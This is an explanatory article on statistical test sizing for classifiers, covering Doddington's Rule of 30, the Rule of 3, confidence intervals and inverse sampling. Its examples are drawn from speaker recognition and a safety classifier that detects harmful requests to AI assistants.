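# How Many Errors a Classifier Test Needs: Doddington's Rule of 30 and the Estimation of Rare Error Rates

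## Counting two kinds of error at a chosen threshold

A classifier sorts cases into two groups, such as recordings that do or do not contain a given person's voice, or chatbot messages that do or do not ask for something harmful. People who build or buy a classifier usually estimate how often it errs by running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. A good classifier makes few mistakes, so the count can be too small to give a reliable estimate of the error rate. Doddington's Rule of 30, a rule of thumb from speaker recognition, sets the minimum at 30 errors. Understanding why a minimum is needed requires knowing exactly what to count and how much the count varies by chance between tests.

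### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

A *trial* is one labelled case on which the classifier makes one decision. Much of the vocabulary comes from speaker recognition, where a trial pairs a recording with a named speaker and the classifier decides whether that speaker is talking. It is a *target trial* if the named speaker is talking and a *non-target trial* otherwise. The same terms apply to other detectors, such as a filter for harmful requests, where a harmful request is a target trial and a safe one is a non-target trial.

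Many classifiers compute a score for each trial before any decision comes out. By convention the score rises as the evidence for a target gets stronger. A *threshold* then turns the score into a decision: accept the trial at or above it, reject the trial below it. Two mistakes are possible. Rejecting a target trial is a *miss*, and accepting a non-target trial is a *false alarm*. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognisers, give each mistake its own rate with its own denominator:

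miss rate = misses ÷ target trials

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ non-target trials

The denominators differ because a miss can happen only on a target trial and a false alarm only on a non-target trial. Pooling the errors into one rate makes the result depend on the mix of trials in the test. For example, a detector that misses 1% of targets and raises false alarms on 0.1% of non-targets should make about 30 misses and 30 false alarms on 3,000 target trials and 30,000 non-target trials. That is 60 errors in 33,000 trials, or a pooled rate of 0.18%. If the tester cuts the non-target trials to 3,000, the same detector should make about 33 errors in 6,000 trials, and the pooled rate triples to 0.55%.

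The test's design mostly determines the mix of target and non-target trials. NIST, the US standards institute, has run a series of speaker recognition tests since 1996. Its plan for one of them, *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (1999), called for comparing each recording in the one-speaker test with 11 candidate speakers. At most one of the 11 could be the person talking, so non-target trials outnumbered target trials by at least ten to one.

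Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier for conversations with AI assistants, tested on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the safe requests (85 of them), the classifier missed 317 of the harmful ones, or 21.4%. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% (171), the same classifier with the same scores missed 169, or 11.4%.

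### The DET curve, and where the errors run out

Each threshold gives one *operating point*, with one miss rate and one false-alarm rate. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, by Martin, Doddington and colleagues, introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve in 1997. It shows all the operating points together by plotting the miss rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The older ROC curve plots correct detections against false alarms on linear scales, so the curves of good systems bunch together in the upper left corner and are hard to tell apart.

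The DET curve avoids this by stretching both axes. It plots each rate at its normal deviate, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which that share of the area lies. An error rate of 1% sits at −2.33 and one of 0.1% at −3.09, so small rates are still visibly separated. The stretching also tends to straighten the curve. If target and non-target scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, raising the threshold by one standard deviation moves the miss rate up one unit on its axis and the false-alarm rate down one unit on the other, so the curve is a straight line. Martin and colleagues found that real curves from speaker and language recognition were close to straight over a wide part of their range.

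Under the same bell-curve assumption, we can calculate how the error counts in the running example change as the threshold moves from its starting value.

| Threshold moved by | Expected misses in 3,000 target trials | Expected false alarms in 30,000 non-target trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation down | 1.3 | 549 |
| ½ standard deviation down | 7 | 144 |
| no change | 30 | 30 |
| ½ standard deviation up | 102 | 5 |
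| 1 standard deviation up | 277 | 0.6 |

At the highest of these thresholds, the test will more likely than not produce no false alarms. Ten times as many non-target trials would raise the expected count from 0.6 to about 6, but raising the threshold by another half a standard deviation would bring it back below one. Any finite set of non-target trials has a highest score, and a threshold above that score gives zero false alarms whatever the true rate. Likewise, a threshold below the lowest target score gives zero misses. Brümmer and de Villiers start from the observation that, however large the test and however accurate the system, some operating points will yield no observed errors and others will yield too few for a reliable estimate.

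Splitting a test into parts has a similar effect. At the 5% limit, Ovalle and colleagues counted 71 misses among 1,040 harmful responses from AI assistants, which is more than enough for the rule of 30. They counted no misses among the 75 in the fraud category.

### Which operating point matters

The *detection cost function* puts the two error rates together according to the intended use. It needs a prior, meaning the share of targets expected in use, and a cost for each mistake:

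cost = prior × miss cost × miss rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm cost × false-alarm rate

The prior describes the application, and Brümmer and de Villiers point out that it need not match the share of targets in the test. In 1999 NIST used a miss cost of 10, a false-alarm cost of 1 and a prior of 0.01. In its plan for the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) set both costs to 1 and used two priors, 0.01 and 0.005, averaging the results. The 2024 plan also divides the cost by what one would pay for rejecting every trial unheard, which leaves a simpler expression:

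normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

Here β is the ratio of the false-alarm cost to the miss cost, multiplied by (1 − prior) / prior. It is 99 and 199 for the two 2024 settings. The same formula gives 9.9 for the 1999 values.

In the running example, with the 1999 values, misses contribute 0.0100 to the normalised cost and false alarms contribute 0.0099. With a β of 199, misses still contribute 0.0100, but false alarms contribute 0.199. One extra false alarm among the 30,000 non-target trials then changes the cost about as much as 20 extra misses, so chance variation in the cost comes almost entirely from the false-alarm count.

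The prior and the costs also determine the best threshold. If the scores are well-calibrated log-likelihood ratios (the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is when the target is present than when it is absent), expected cost is lowest when the threshold is the natural logarithm of β, which is 4.6 and 5.3 for the 2024 settings. "Operating point" can therefore mean either the threshold or the prior and costs that determine it.

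A test that is large enough at one operating point can be too small at another. For its 2010 evaluation, NIST raised β from 9.9 to 999, which raised the best threshold and made false alarms rarer. Brümmer and de Villiers, who took part, recall that false alarms were scarce at the new threshold and that NIST had underestimated how many trials it would need.

### How far a count strays by luck

The *binomial model* is the standard description of such counts. It assumes that *n* trials of one kind, such as all the non-target trials, are independent and have the same probability *p* of an error. Independence is doubtful when trials share a speaker or a recording, but assuming it simplifies the arithmetic.

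Each trial adds either 0 or 1 to the error count. That 0 or 1 has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For independent trials the averages add up and so do the variances, so the whole count has an expected value of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, and the standard deviation is close to √(*np*). Dividing it by the expected count gives the relative uncertainty:

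√(*np*) ÷ *np* = 1 ÷ √(*np*)

The product *np* is the expected number of errors, so the relative uncertainty of a small error rate is about one over the square root of the error count. More trials reduce this uncertainty only by producing more errors. One expected error gives a relative standard deviation of 100%, ten give 32%, 30 give 18%, 100 give 10% and 1,000 give 3%. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many errors.

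*Rare Event Simulation* (2015), a work on estimating small probabilities by random sampling, gives the same formula and also rearranges it to find the number of trials needed. A relative standard deviation of δ requires about 1 ÷ (*p*δ²) trials. For a δ of 10%, the running example would need 10,000 target trials for the miss rate and 100,000 non-target trials for the false-alarm rate, and would produce about 100 errors of each kind.

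With the planned 3,000 target trials and 30,000 non-target trials, the expected counts are 30 misses and 30 false alarms, each with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Although there are ten times as many non-target trials, the relative precision is the same for both error rates because false alarms are ten times rarer than misses. In about 96% of such tests, the false-alarm count will fall between 19 and 41, so the measured rate will be between 0.063% and 0.137% when the true rate is 0.1%.

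The shortcut, one over the square root of the error count, depends on errors being rare. The 317 missed requests in the Iris test were 21.4% of the harmful ones, so the factor 1 − *p* is not close to 1. The shortcut gives a relative standard deviation of 5.6%, slightly more cautious than the 5.0% from the full formula.

In a test of the same detector on only 1,000 non-target trials, the expected number of false alarms is one. The binomial model gives a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. The measured rate could easily be 0, 0.1% or 0.2%, and a tester who got zero would have a better-looking figure than one who ran 30,000 trials and found 30 false alarms. The problem gets worse as the true rate gets smaller. As *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021)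 explains, the counted estimate of a tiny probability is most likely to be zero unless the number of trials is huge. An estimate of zero falls short of the true value by 100%.

In a real test, the tester doesn't know *p* and has to use the observed count in place of the expected one. When the expected count is about 30, this changes the estimated uncertainty only slightly. A count of 24 gives a relative uncertainty of 20% and a count of 36 gives 17%, while the correct figure is 18%. When the expected count is about one, the substitution is nearly useless. A count of four gives 50% when the correct figure is 100%, and a count of zero gives no estimate because the formula would divide by zero.

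### Confidence intervals and coverage

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the data. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains its level, such as 95%, by imagining that the sampling is repeated many times and a new interval is computed from each sample. About 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method over many tests, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

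*Coverage* is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, and it can differ from the advertised level. The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations. For 30 misses in 3,000 trials, it runs from 0.64% to 1.36%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed this interval's coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592.

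The drop comes from tests with exactly one error, which are about 15% of all tests. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96 divided by the number of trials, which is slightly above 0.5% for 591 trials and slightly below it for 592, so the extra trial makes every one-error interval fail. Most of the remaining failures are tests with no errors, for which the formula gives an interval of zero width at zero. With either number of trials, the expected number of errors is just under three.

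## Choosing how many errors a test must contain

Two or three errors are too few to support even the textbook interval, so a tester has to decide beforehand how many are enough. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives the Rule of 30, which it credits to George Doddington. Under this rule, a test must produce at least 30 errors before the tester can say, with 90% confidence, that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate.

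The 30% is relative to the observed rate. In their example, a test produces 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, an observed rate of 1%. The true rate should then lie between 0.7% and 1.3%. The error count and the percentage are both 30 by coincidence. A band of ±20% needs 68 errors, and one of ±10% about 271.

### From a workshop in Avignon to an international standard

Doddington, who worked on NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, presented the rule in 1998 at a workshop in Avignon on speaker recognition and its commercial and forensic uses. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000), a journal article based on three talks from that workshop, uses DET curves to report the results of NIST's 1998 evaluation. It also examines how performance changed with the speaker's sex, the telephone handset and the length of the recording. Each curve is based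 on fewer errors when the results are split in these ways, so the evaluators needed a minimum number of errors.

Measuring a change in a small error rate between years also requires enough errors in both years' tests. For example, Martin and Przybocki (2001), in *The NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, considered how much systems had measurably improved since 1996.

Mansfield, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and Wayman, of San Jose State University, applied the rule to fingerprints, faces and other biometrics. They advise testers to recruit as many volunteers as is practical, then collect enough attempts from each for the total to exceed what the Rule of 30 requires (or the Rule of 3, which covers tests with no errors). They put the number of people first because they think the rule is over-optimistic when the same people supply many trials. After the test, they advise testers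 to estimate the uncertainty from the data and check whether the test was large enough.

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric performance testing, contains the second of these steps in nearly the same words, but makes it a requirement rather than advice. *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015), a talk by a NIST statistician, quotes the clause, which uses "shall", the word that marks an obligation in ISO's standards. ISO has since marked the standard's second edition, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), for revision and lists a draft replacement.

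### Deriving the number

For a small error rate, the relative standard deviation of the error count is about 1 ÷ √*k*, where *k* is the number of errors. If the count follows a bell curve, it stays within *z* standard deviations of its expected value with a probability that depends only on *z*. For a probability of 90%, *z* is 1.645, and for 95% it is 1.96. So the half-width of the band, written as a fraction *r* of the rate, is

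*r* = *z* ÷ √*k*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*z* ÷ *r*)²

With *z* = 1.645 and *r* = 0.3, *z*/*r* is 5.48 and its square is 30.07. Neither the number of trials nor the error rate appears in the formula, so the same minimum of 30 errors applies to misses and to false alarms.

A band of 50% needs 11 errors, while one of 10% is five times tighter and takes 25 times as many.

The derivation assumes that errors are rare, which makes the rule a little too cautious when they are common. At an error rate of 20%, restoring the factor 1 − *p* lowers the requirement from 30 errors to 24. The derivation also uses a bell curve as an approximation and does not clearly distinguish between a band centred on the true error rate and one centred on the observed rate, which makes the rule less cautious than it should be.

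### Checking the rule against exact probabilities

When trials are many and errors rare, the binomial model gives almost the same probabilities as the *Poisson distribution*, which depends only on the expected number of errors, λ. The probability of exactly *k* errors is

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

With this formula one can check the rule without the bell curve, either before the test or after it.

When a test has produced 30 errors, the exact 90% interval for the expected count runs from 21.6 to 40.7. An expected count of 21.6 would give 30 or more errors only 5% of the time, and an expected count of 40.7 would give 30 or fewer only 5% of the time. For 30 misses in 3,000 target trials, the interval for the miss rate runs from 0.72% to 1.36%, or from 28% below the observed rate to 36% above it. The rule's symmetrical band of 0.7% to 1.3% therefore starts slightly too low and ends too low. Buyers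 usually worry about the upper end, which in the exact interval does not come within 30% of the observed rate until the test has produced 41 errors.

Suppose a planned test is expected to produce 30 errors. Under the rule, the true rate should lie within 30% of the observed rate. If 23 errors occur, the upper end of that range is 1.3 × 23 = 29.9 errors, just below the true value of 30. If 43 occur, the lower end is 0.7 × 43 = 30.1, just above it. The rule therefore holds for counts from 24 to 42, which occur in 87% of tests under the Poisson distribution.

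Nearly nine in ten failures are tests with too few errors. About 11.5% of all tests produce 23 errors or fewer and understate the detector's error rate by more than the band allows, while only 1.5% produce 43 or more. The claim fails if the error count is 23% below the expected number, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77, but an excess has to reach 43%, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43.

If the band is instead centered on the true rate, the claim is that the observed count will fall within 30% of the expected count. Counts from 21 to 39 satisfy this, and 92% of tests produce a count in that range. The bell-curve derivation gives 90% for both claims, which falls between the two exact answers.

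This is good agreement for a rule of thumb, and one extra expected error almost removes the discrepancy. With 31 expected errors, the band around the observed rate contains the true rate in 90.5% of tests. The approximation is worse for smaller counts. With 11 expected errors, the 50% band around the observed rate contains the true rate in 86% of tests. If a test produces 11 errors, the exact 90% interval for the expected count is 6.2 to 18.2, or from 44% below the observed count to 66% above it.

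### Why published tables differ

Iyer's talk includes a table of the number of errors needed for several bands and confidence levels. For a 30% band, the table lists 30 errors at 90% confidence, as in Doddington's rule, and 50 at 95% confidence, although (1.96 ÷ 0.3)² is only about 43. Iyer describes the entries as approximate solutions to a nonlinear equation but does not give the equation.

The likely explanation is that Iyer's band surrounds the observed rate. The observed rate then has to fall between 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the true rate. If the count still follows a bell curve, the number of errors has to satisfy

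Φ(*r*√*k* ÷ (1 − *r*)) − Φ(−*r*√*k* ÷ (1 + *r*)) = confidence level

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve's area that lies below *x*. Here *k* sits inside two different terms, so no rearrangement isolates it, and one has to find it by trial. The table below gives the solutions for a 30% band, next to the simple formula and Iyer's entries. The last column uses the Poisson distribution to find how often the band around the observed rate would contain the true rate if Iyer's number were the expected count.

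| Confidence wanted | Simple formula, (*z* ÷ *r*)² | Band around observed rate, solved for *k* | Iyer's table | Exact coverage with Iyer's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 81.3% |
| 90% | 30 | 33 | 30 | 87.1% |
| 95% | 43 | 51 | 50 | 95.1% |
| 99% | 74 | 102 | 92 | 99.0% |

The explanation works well at 95% and 99%, where Iyer's numbers are far from the simple formula's but give almost exactly the intended coverage. The simple formula's 43 expected errors for 95% give only 92.7%. Iyer's 30 is the exception, because its coverage is three points short of 90%. It is unclear whether Iyer's approximation happened to give 30 or Iyer kept the traditional figure.

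The choice of centre matters less for narrow bands, because 1 ÷ 1.1 and 1 ÷ 0.9 are nearly the same distance from 1. For a 10% band at 90% confidence, the simple formula gives 271 errors, Iyer gives 276, and Mansfield and Wayman give 260 without showing the calculation. By the simple formula, 260 errors correspond to a band of 10.2% and 276 to one of 9.9%, so the choice among these figures makes no practical difference. For wide bands at 95% or 99% confidence, Iyer's numbers are preferable to those from the simple formula.

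### Turning errors into trials

A tester cannot order a number of errors, only a number of trials. If the expected error rate is *p*, the number of trials that should produce *k* errors is

*N* = *k* ÷ *p*

and each kind of error needs its own calculation. Mansfield and Wayman work through performance goals of 1% for misses and 0.1% for false alarms. The rule then calls for 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 target trials and 30 ÷ 0.001 = 30,000 non-target trials, which are the sizes in the running example. Other bands scale accordingly.

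| Band at 90% confidence | Errors of each kind | Target trials, miss rate 1% | Non-target trials, false-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 68 | 6,800 | 68,000 |
| 10% | 271 | 27,100 | 271,000 |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate need not have the same band. When β is 199, false alarms dominate the normalised cost. Cutting the target trials from 3,000 to 1,100 would then widen the band on the miss rate from 30% to 50%, but the relative standard deviation of the cost would stay at about 17.4%. A tester who cares only about that cost could therefore run almost two thirds fewer target trials.

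The formula also needs *p*, the rate the test is supposed to measure. Mansfield and Wayman include rough expected error rates among the things to find out before planning a test, and a small pilot or the results of a similar system can supply them. If the guess is wrong, the test will be more or less precise than planned. If the detector's false alarm rate is half what was expected, the 30,000 non-target trials will yield about 15 false alarms, and the simple formula gives a band of 42%. If the rate is twice what was expected, they will yield about 60, and the band is 21%. A better classifier needs a larger test to reach the same precision, so a test that was big enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

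Even a correct guess of the error rate gives only the expected number of errors. When that number is 30, 48% of tests will produce fewer than 30. If a tester needs at least 30 misses and at least 30 false alarms, only about 27% of tests of the planned size will produce both. For a 90% chance of at least 30 errors of one kind, a tester should plan for an expected count of about 37, which means 3,700 target trials or 37,000 non-target trials in the running example.

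How strictly to treat the figure of 30 depends on its purpose. As a planning figure, it sets the test's typical precision, and a count of 27 is acceptable because the band is still only about ±32%. If a contract or standard requires 30 observed errors, it is worth making the test larger to leave a margin.

Adding trials eventually stops helping because, according to Mansfield and Wayman, beyond some test size an unrepresentative environment or set of volunteers causes more error in the estimate than the limited number of trials does. Counting 1,000 errors narrows the 90% band to ±5% of the observed rate, but if the recordings came from quiet offices and the customer will use the detector in cars, the true rate in use could easily lie outside that band.

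### The case for 100 errors

Researchers in character recognition arrived at a higher number at about the same time as Doddington. *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) recommends at least 10,000 independent characters when the expected error rate is about 1%, or about 100 errors. They say that with a test of this size, with 95% confidence, the true error rate is no worse than 1.25*E* and a difference of 0.3*E* between two recognisers is significant, where *E* is the best recogniser's error rate on the test.

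One can reconstruct the factor of 1.25 from the formula for *k*. Guyon and colleagues guard only against the true error rate being higher than the observed rate, so all of the permitted 5% goes into one tail of the bell curve and *z* is again 1.645. Suppose the observed rate *E* should fall short of the true rate *p* by no more than 20%. Then *E* is at least 0.8*p*, so *p* is at most 1.25*E*. This requires (1.645 ÷ 0.2)², or 68, errors.

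That still leaves a gap between 68 and 100. A more cautious calculation replaces the bell curve with the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent trials falls far from its expected value. In its usual form, the probability of falling short of an expected count λ by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−δ²λ ÷ 2). Setting this to 5% with δ = 0.2 gives a λ of 150. The round figure of 100 lies between 68 and 150, and in practice it more than meets the guarantee, since the exact Poisson calculation for 100 observed errors gives a 95% upper limit of 1.18*E*.

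The other promise better explains why someone might want 100 errors. If two equally good recognisers each make about 100 errors on separate tests, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. In 95% of comparisons, the difference will be within 1.96 times that, or 28 errors, which is close to 0.3*E*. With 30 errors each, the same calculation gives 15 errors, or half of *E*. So a test that satisfies the Rule of 30 gives a rough estimate of how good one classifier is, but it may not be enough to show that a rival making 40% fewer errors is better.

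Testers can do better than this by running both classifiers on the same trials. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, describes a machine-learning competition that ranked its entries with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Trials that both classifiers get wrong don't help show which is better, and excluding them removes some of the noise.

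The same competition used the 100-error rule. Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, states it as *N* = 100 ÷ *p* and estimates the unknown *p* by running simple classifiers first. In a task to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people, a basic method had an error rate of about 15%. The rule gave 100 ÷ 0.15 = 667, and Guyon kept 700 test examples. The best entries also had error rates of about 15%, so the estimate was sound. If the entrants had halved the error rate, the test would have contained only about 50 errors.

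Guyon's *p* combines the two kinds of error, while the competition scored entries on the average of the two classes' error rates. When the classes differ in size, as in the competition's drug-discovery data, 100 combined errors could include very few from the smaller class. Applying *N* = *k* ÷ *p* to each kind of error separately avoids this, whether *k* is 30 or 100.

### Testing until the thirtieth error

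In Iyer's interpretation of the rule, the tester solves *N* × *p* = 30 for *N*, as above, and runs that many trials. Iyer rejects the literal reading, in which the tester keeps running trials until 30 errors have occurred. Under that reading, the number of trials is random, so the tester can't know in advance how large a test to prepare.

This is a fair warning about budgets. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the thirtieth false alarm will occur after 30,000 trials on average, but in 5% of tests it will occur before trial 21,600 and in another 5% after trial 39,500. A laboratory that has to recruit volunteers or pay for labels may not be able to accommodate that spread, but it hardly matters to a tester who can generate or replay trials cheaply.

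The literal reading is nevertheless a sound statistical method, and more than fifty years older than the Rule of 30. Haldane (1945) analysed this procedure, now called *inverse binomial sampling*, in *On a method of estimating frequencies*. It fixes the number of errors and lets the number of trials vary, the reverse of ordinary sampling. Heimann and colleagues (2014), in *Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates under Inverse Sampling*, say that Haldane's example came from the study of blood and that epidemiologists often use such schemes when the event of interest is rare.

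The method needs a small change to the estimate. If the test stops at the *k*th error, after *N* trials, the obvious estimate *k* ÷ *N* is too high on average, because the last trial is an error by design. Haldane's estimate leaves that trial out of both numbers:

estimated error rate = (*k* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate. The proof is short. For the *k*th error to fall on trial *n*, the first *n* − 1 trials must contain exactly *k* − 1 errors, so the probability that *N* = *n* is

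C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Multiplying C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) by (*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1) turns it into C(*n* − 2, *k* − 2). Apart from one spare factor of *p*, the result is the probability that error number *k* − 1 falls on trial *n* − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all values of *n*, which leaves *p*.

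With *k* = 30, the uncorrected estimate is too high by about 3.4%. That is small compared with a band of 30%, but the correction requires no extra trials. If the thirtieth false alarm comes on trial 30,000, the corrected estimate is 29 ÷ 29,999, or 0.0967%, and the exact 90% interval runs from 0.072% to 0.132%.

The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to estimating the share of a rare species in a catch. The observer waits for the twentieth rare fish, then notes the total catch. If the total is 10,000 fish, the estimate is 19 ÷ 9,999, or 0.19%, with a relative standard error of 23.5%. Waiting for 30 rare fish would reduce the relative standard error to 18.9%, slightly more than the 18.3% that the shortcut 1 ÷ √*k* gives for an ordinary test with 30 expected errors.

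The great advantage of inverse sampling is that its relative precision hardly depends on the true error rate. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, cite the result that the relative mean square error of Haldane's estimate (the average squared error divided by *p*²) is below 1 ÷ (*k* − 2) for every *p*. No test of fixed size can guarantee a set relative accuracy for every *p*, and *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) makes the same point about estimating odds. A tester with no idea of the error rate therefore has good reason to keep testing until a chosen number of errors has occurred.

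The Rule of 30 holds about as well when a test stops at the thirtieth error as it does in a fixed-size test. When errors are rare, the true rate lies within 30% of Haldane's estimate in about 89% of such tests.

Mendo and Hernando define accuracy slightly differently, requiring the estimate and the true rate to differ by no more than a given factor. For a factor of 1.5 and 90% confidence, their best estimator needs 17 errors, and they prove that no estimator based on inverse sampling can achieve this with fewer. The ordinary 50% band needs only 11 because it extends down to half the true rate, while a factor of 1.5 extends down only to two thirds of it. For a factor of 1.3, their formula gives 40 errors. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of methods for deciding when to stop a simulation, identifies results of this kind as the basis for using inverse sampling on rare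 events.

Looser proofs give much larger numbers. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a stopping count that guarantees a relative error below *r* with probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible *p*. The test stops when the number of errors exceeds

(1 + *r*) ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ ((1 + *r*) ln(1 + *r*) − *r*)

For *r* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 this comes to 94.8, so the tester has to wait for the 95th error, about three times as long as Doddington's rule requires. The extra errors are needed because the guarantee rests on a general inequality, not because 30 errors carry less information than the exact calculation implies.

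An open-ended test of a nearly perfect classifier might never end. The 2019 paper therefore relaxes the target by also counting an estimate as accurate enough if its absolute error is below some small amount, whatever its relative error. A tester who does not care about the difference between one false alarm in a million and one in ten million can set that amount accordingly, which limits the number of trials.

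Inverse sampling is easy to confuse with stopping a test when the result looks good, a bad practice that also makes *N* random. Suppose a vendor wants to advertise a false-alarm rate of at most 0.07% for a detector whose true rate is 0.1%. In a single test of 30,000 non-target trials, the vendor needs 21 false alarms or fewer, and the chance of that is about 5%. If the vendor instead checks the rate after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 trials and stops as soon as it is 0.07% or less, the chance rises to 26%. Most of that 26% comes from the first check, which the detector passes with seven false alarms or fewer. It produces ten false alarms on average in 10,000 trials, but seven or fewer in 22% of tests.

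The vendor's stopping point depends on the estimate, so the tests that end early are those in which false alarms happened to be scarce. A tester who has committed to waiting for the thirtieth false alarm cannot stop during such a lull, and each stretch without errors lengthens the test and lowers the estimate by the right amount. This no longer holds if the tester picks *k* after seeing some of the results or moves the threshold partway through, so both need to be fixed before the first trial.

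## What can be said after few errors or none

A tester who runs out of trials before the thirtieth error, or even before the first, can still put an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is easiest to derive when there are no errors.

### No errors in *N* trials

Suppose the detector raises no false alarms in 30,000 non-target trials. Its false-alarm rate could be zero, or just low enough for a lucky result. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors is

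(1 − *p*)^*N*

This probability shrinks as *p* grows, and at some rate it reaches 5%. A detector with a higher rate than that would produce at least one error in more than 95% of tests, so the tester can exclude such rates with 95% confidence. Writing α for the 5% and solving (1 − *p*)^*N* = α gives the exact upper bound:

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*N*)

For 30,000 trials the bound is just under 0.01%, a tenth of the rate expected in the running example.

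The *Rule of 3* is a shortcut for this formula. Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln α, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The bound is therefore about −ln α ÷ *N*. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the tester can say with 95% confidence that

*p* ≤ 3 ÷ *N*

A different confidence level changes only the constant. Iyer lists 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%, so 1,000 error-free trials give a bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9%. Mansfield and Wayman round the 90% constant down to 2 in a footnote, but 2 ÷ *N* gives only 86% confidence.

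The Rule of 3 is slightly too cautious for very short tests. After ten error-free trials, it gives an upper bound of 30% on the error rate, while the exact formula gives 26%. Iyer considers the rule satisfactory from 30 trials upwards. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set nearly the same minimum and urge surgeons to remember the rule when the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

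In the Iris test, Ovalle and colleagues counted no misses among 75 harmful responses in the fraud category, which gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the miss rate for fraud. The classifier missed 6.8% of harmful responses overall. At that rate, 75 responses without a miss would happen only 0.5% of the time, so fraud is probably easier for the classifier to detect. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a reader who searches several categories for a zero has more than one chance of finding one by luck.

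### Why the bound is not an estimate

The bound is the highest rate the test does not exclude, and lower rates fit the data better. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% has a 5% chance of making no errors in 30,000 trials. At 0.0023% the chance is 50%, and at zero it is 100%. The observed rate of 0% is no better as an estimate, since it would be the same after 30 error-free trials as after 30,000. A reader learns far more from the number of trials and the bound together than from either percentage alone.

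Ranking two detectors by observed error rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by upper bound. A detector with no errors in 1,000 trials has a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on its error rate, while one with ten errors in 10,000 trials has a bound of 0.17%. A buyer who needs a guarantee therefore has more reason to trust the second detector.

Combining bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a detector can fail in two separate ways, and a tester runs 3,000 error-free trials for each. The 95% bound on each error rate is 0.1%, and the two bounds add up to 0.2%. But the probability that both tests are free of errors depends only on the sum of the two true rates, so the 95% bound on that sum is still 0.1%.

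The lower limit on the error rate after an error-free test is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation of counting, because a language model can have a small, nonzero rate of harmful output and still produce none in the sample. No method that uses only the count can raise the limit above zero, since a model that never errs would produce the same count.

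### From one error to ten

The same reasoning gives an upper bound after any number of errors. After *k* errors, the tester looks for the expected count λ at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2! + … + λ^*k* ÷ *k*!) = 0.05

For *k* = 0 this is the Rule of 3 again. For larger *k* there is no simple formula, but readers can find λ with software or a printed table of the chi-square distribution. λ is half the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2(*k* + 1) degrees of freedom, a relationship that Brown and colleagues give.

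| Errors observed | 95% upper bound on the expected count | Bound ÷ observed count | Bound on the rate after 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 0.010% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.016% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0.021% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0.026% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 0.035% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 0.057% |

After one error, the true error rate could easily be more than four times the observed rate. It could also be far lower, since the matching 95% lower bound on the expected number of errors is only 0.05.

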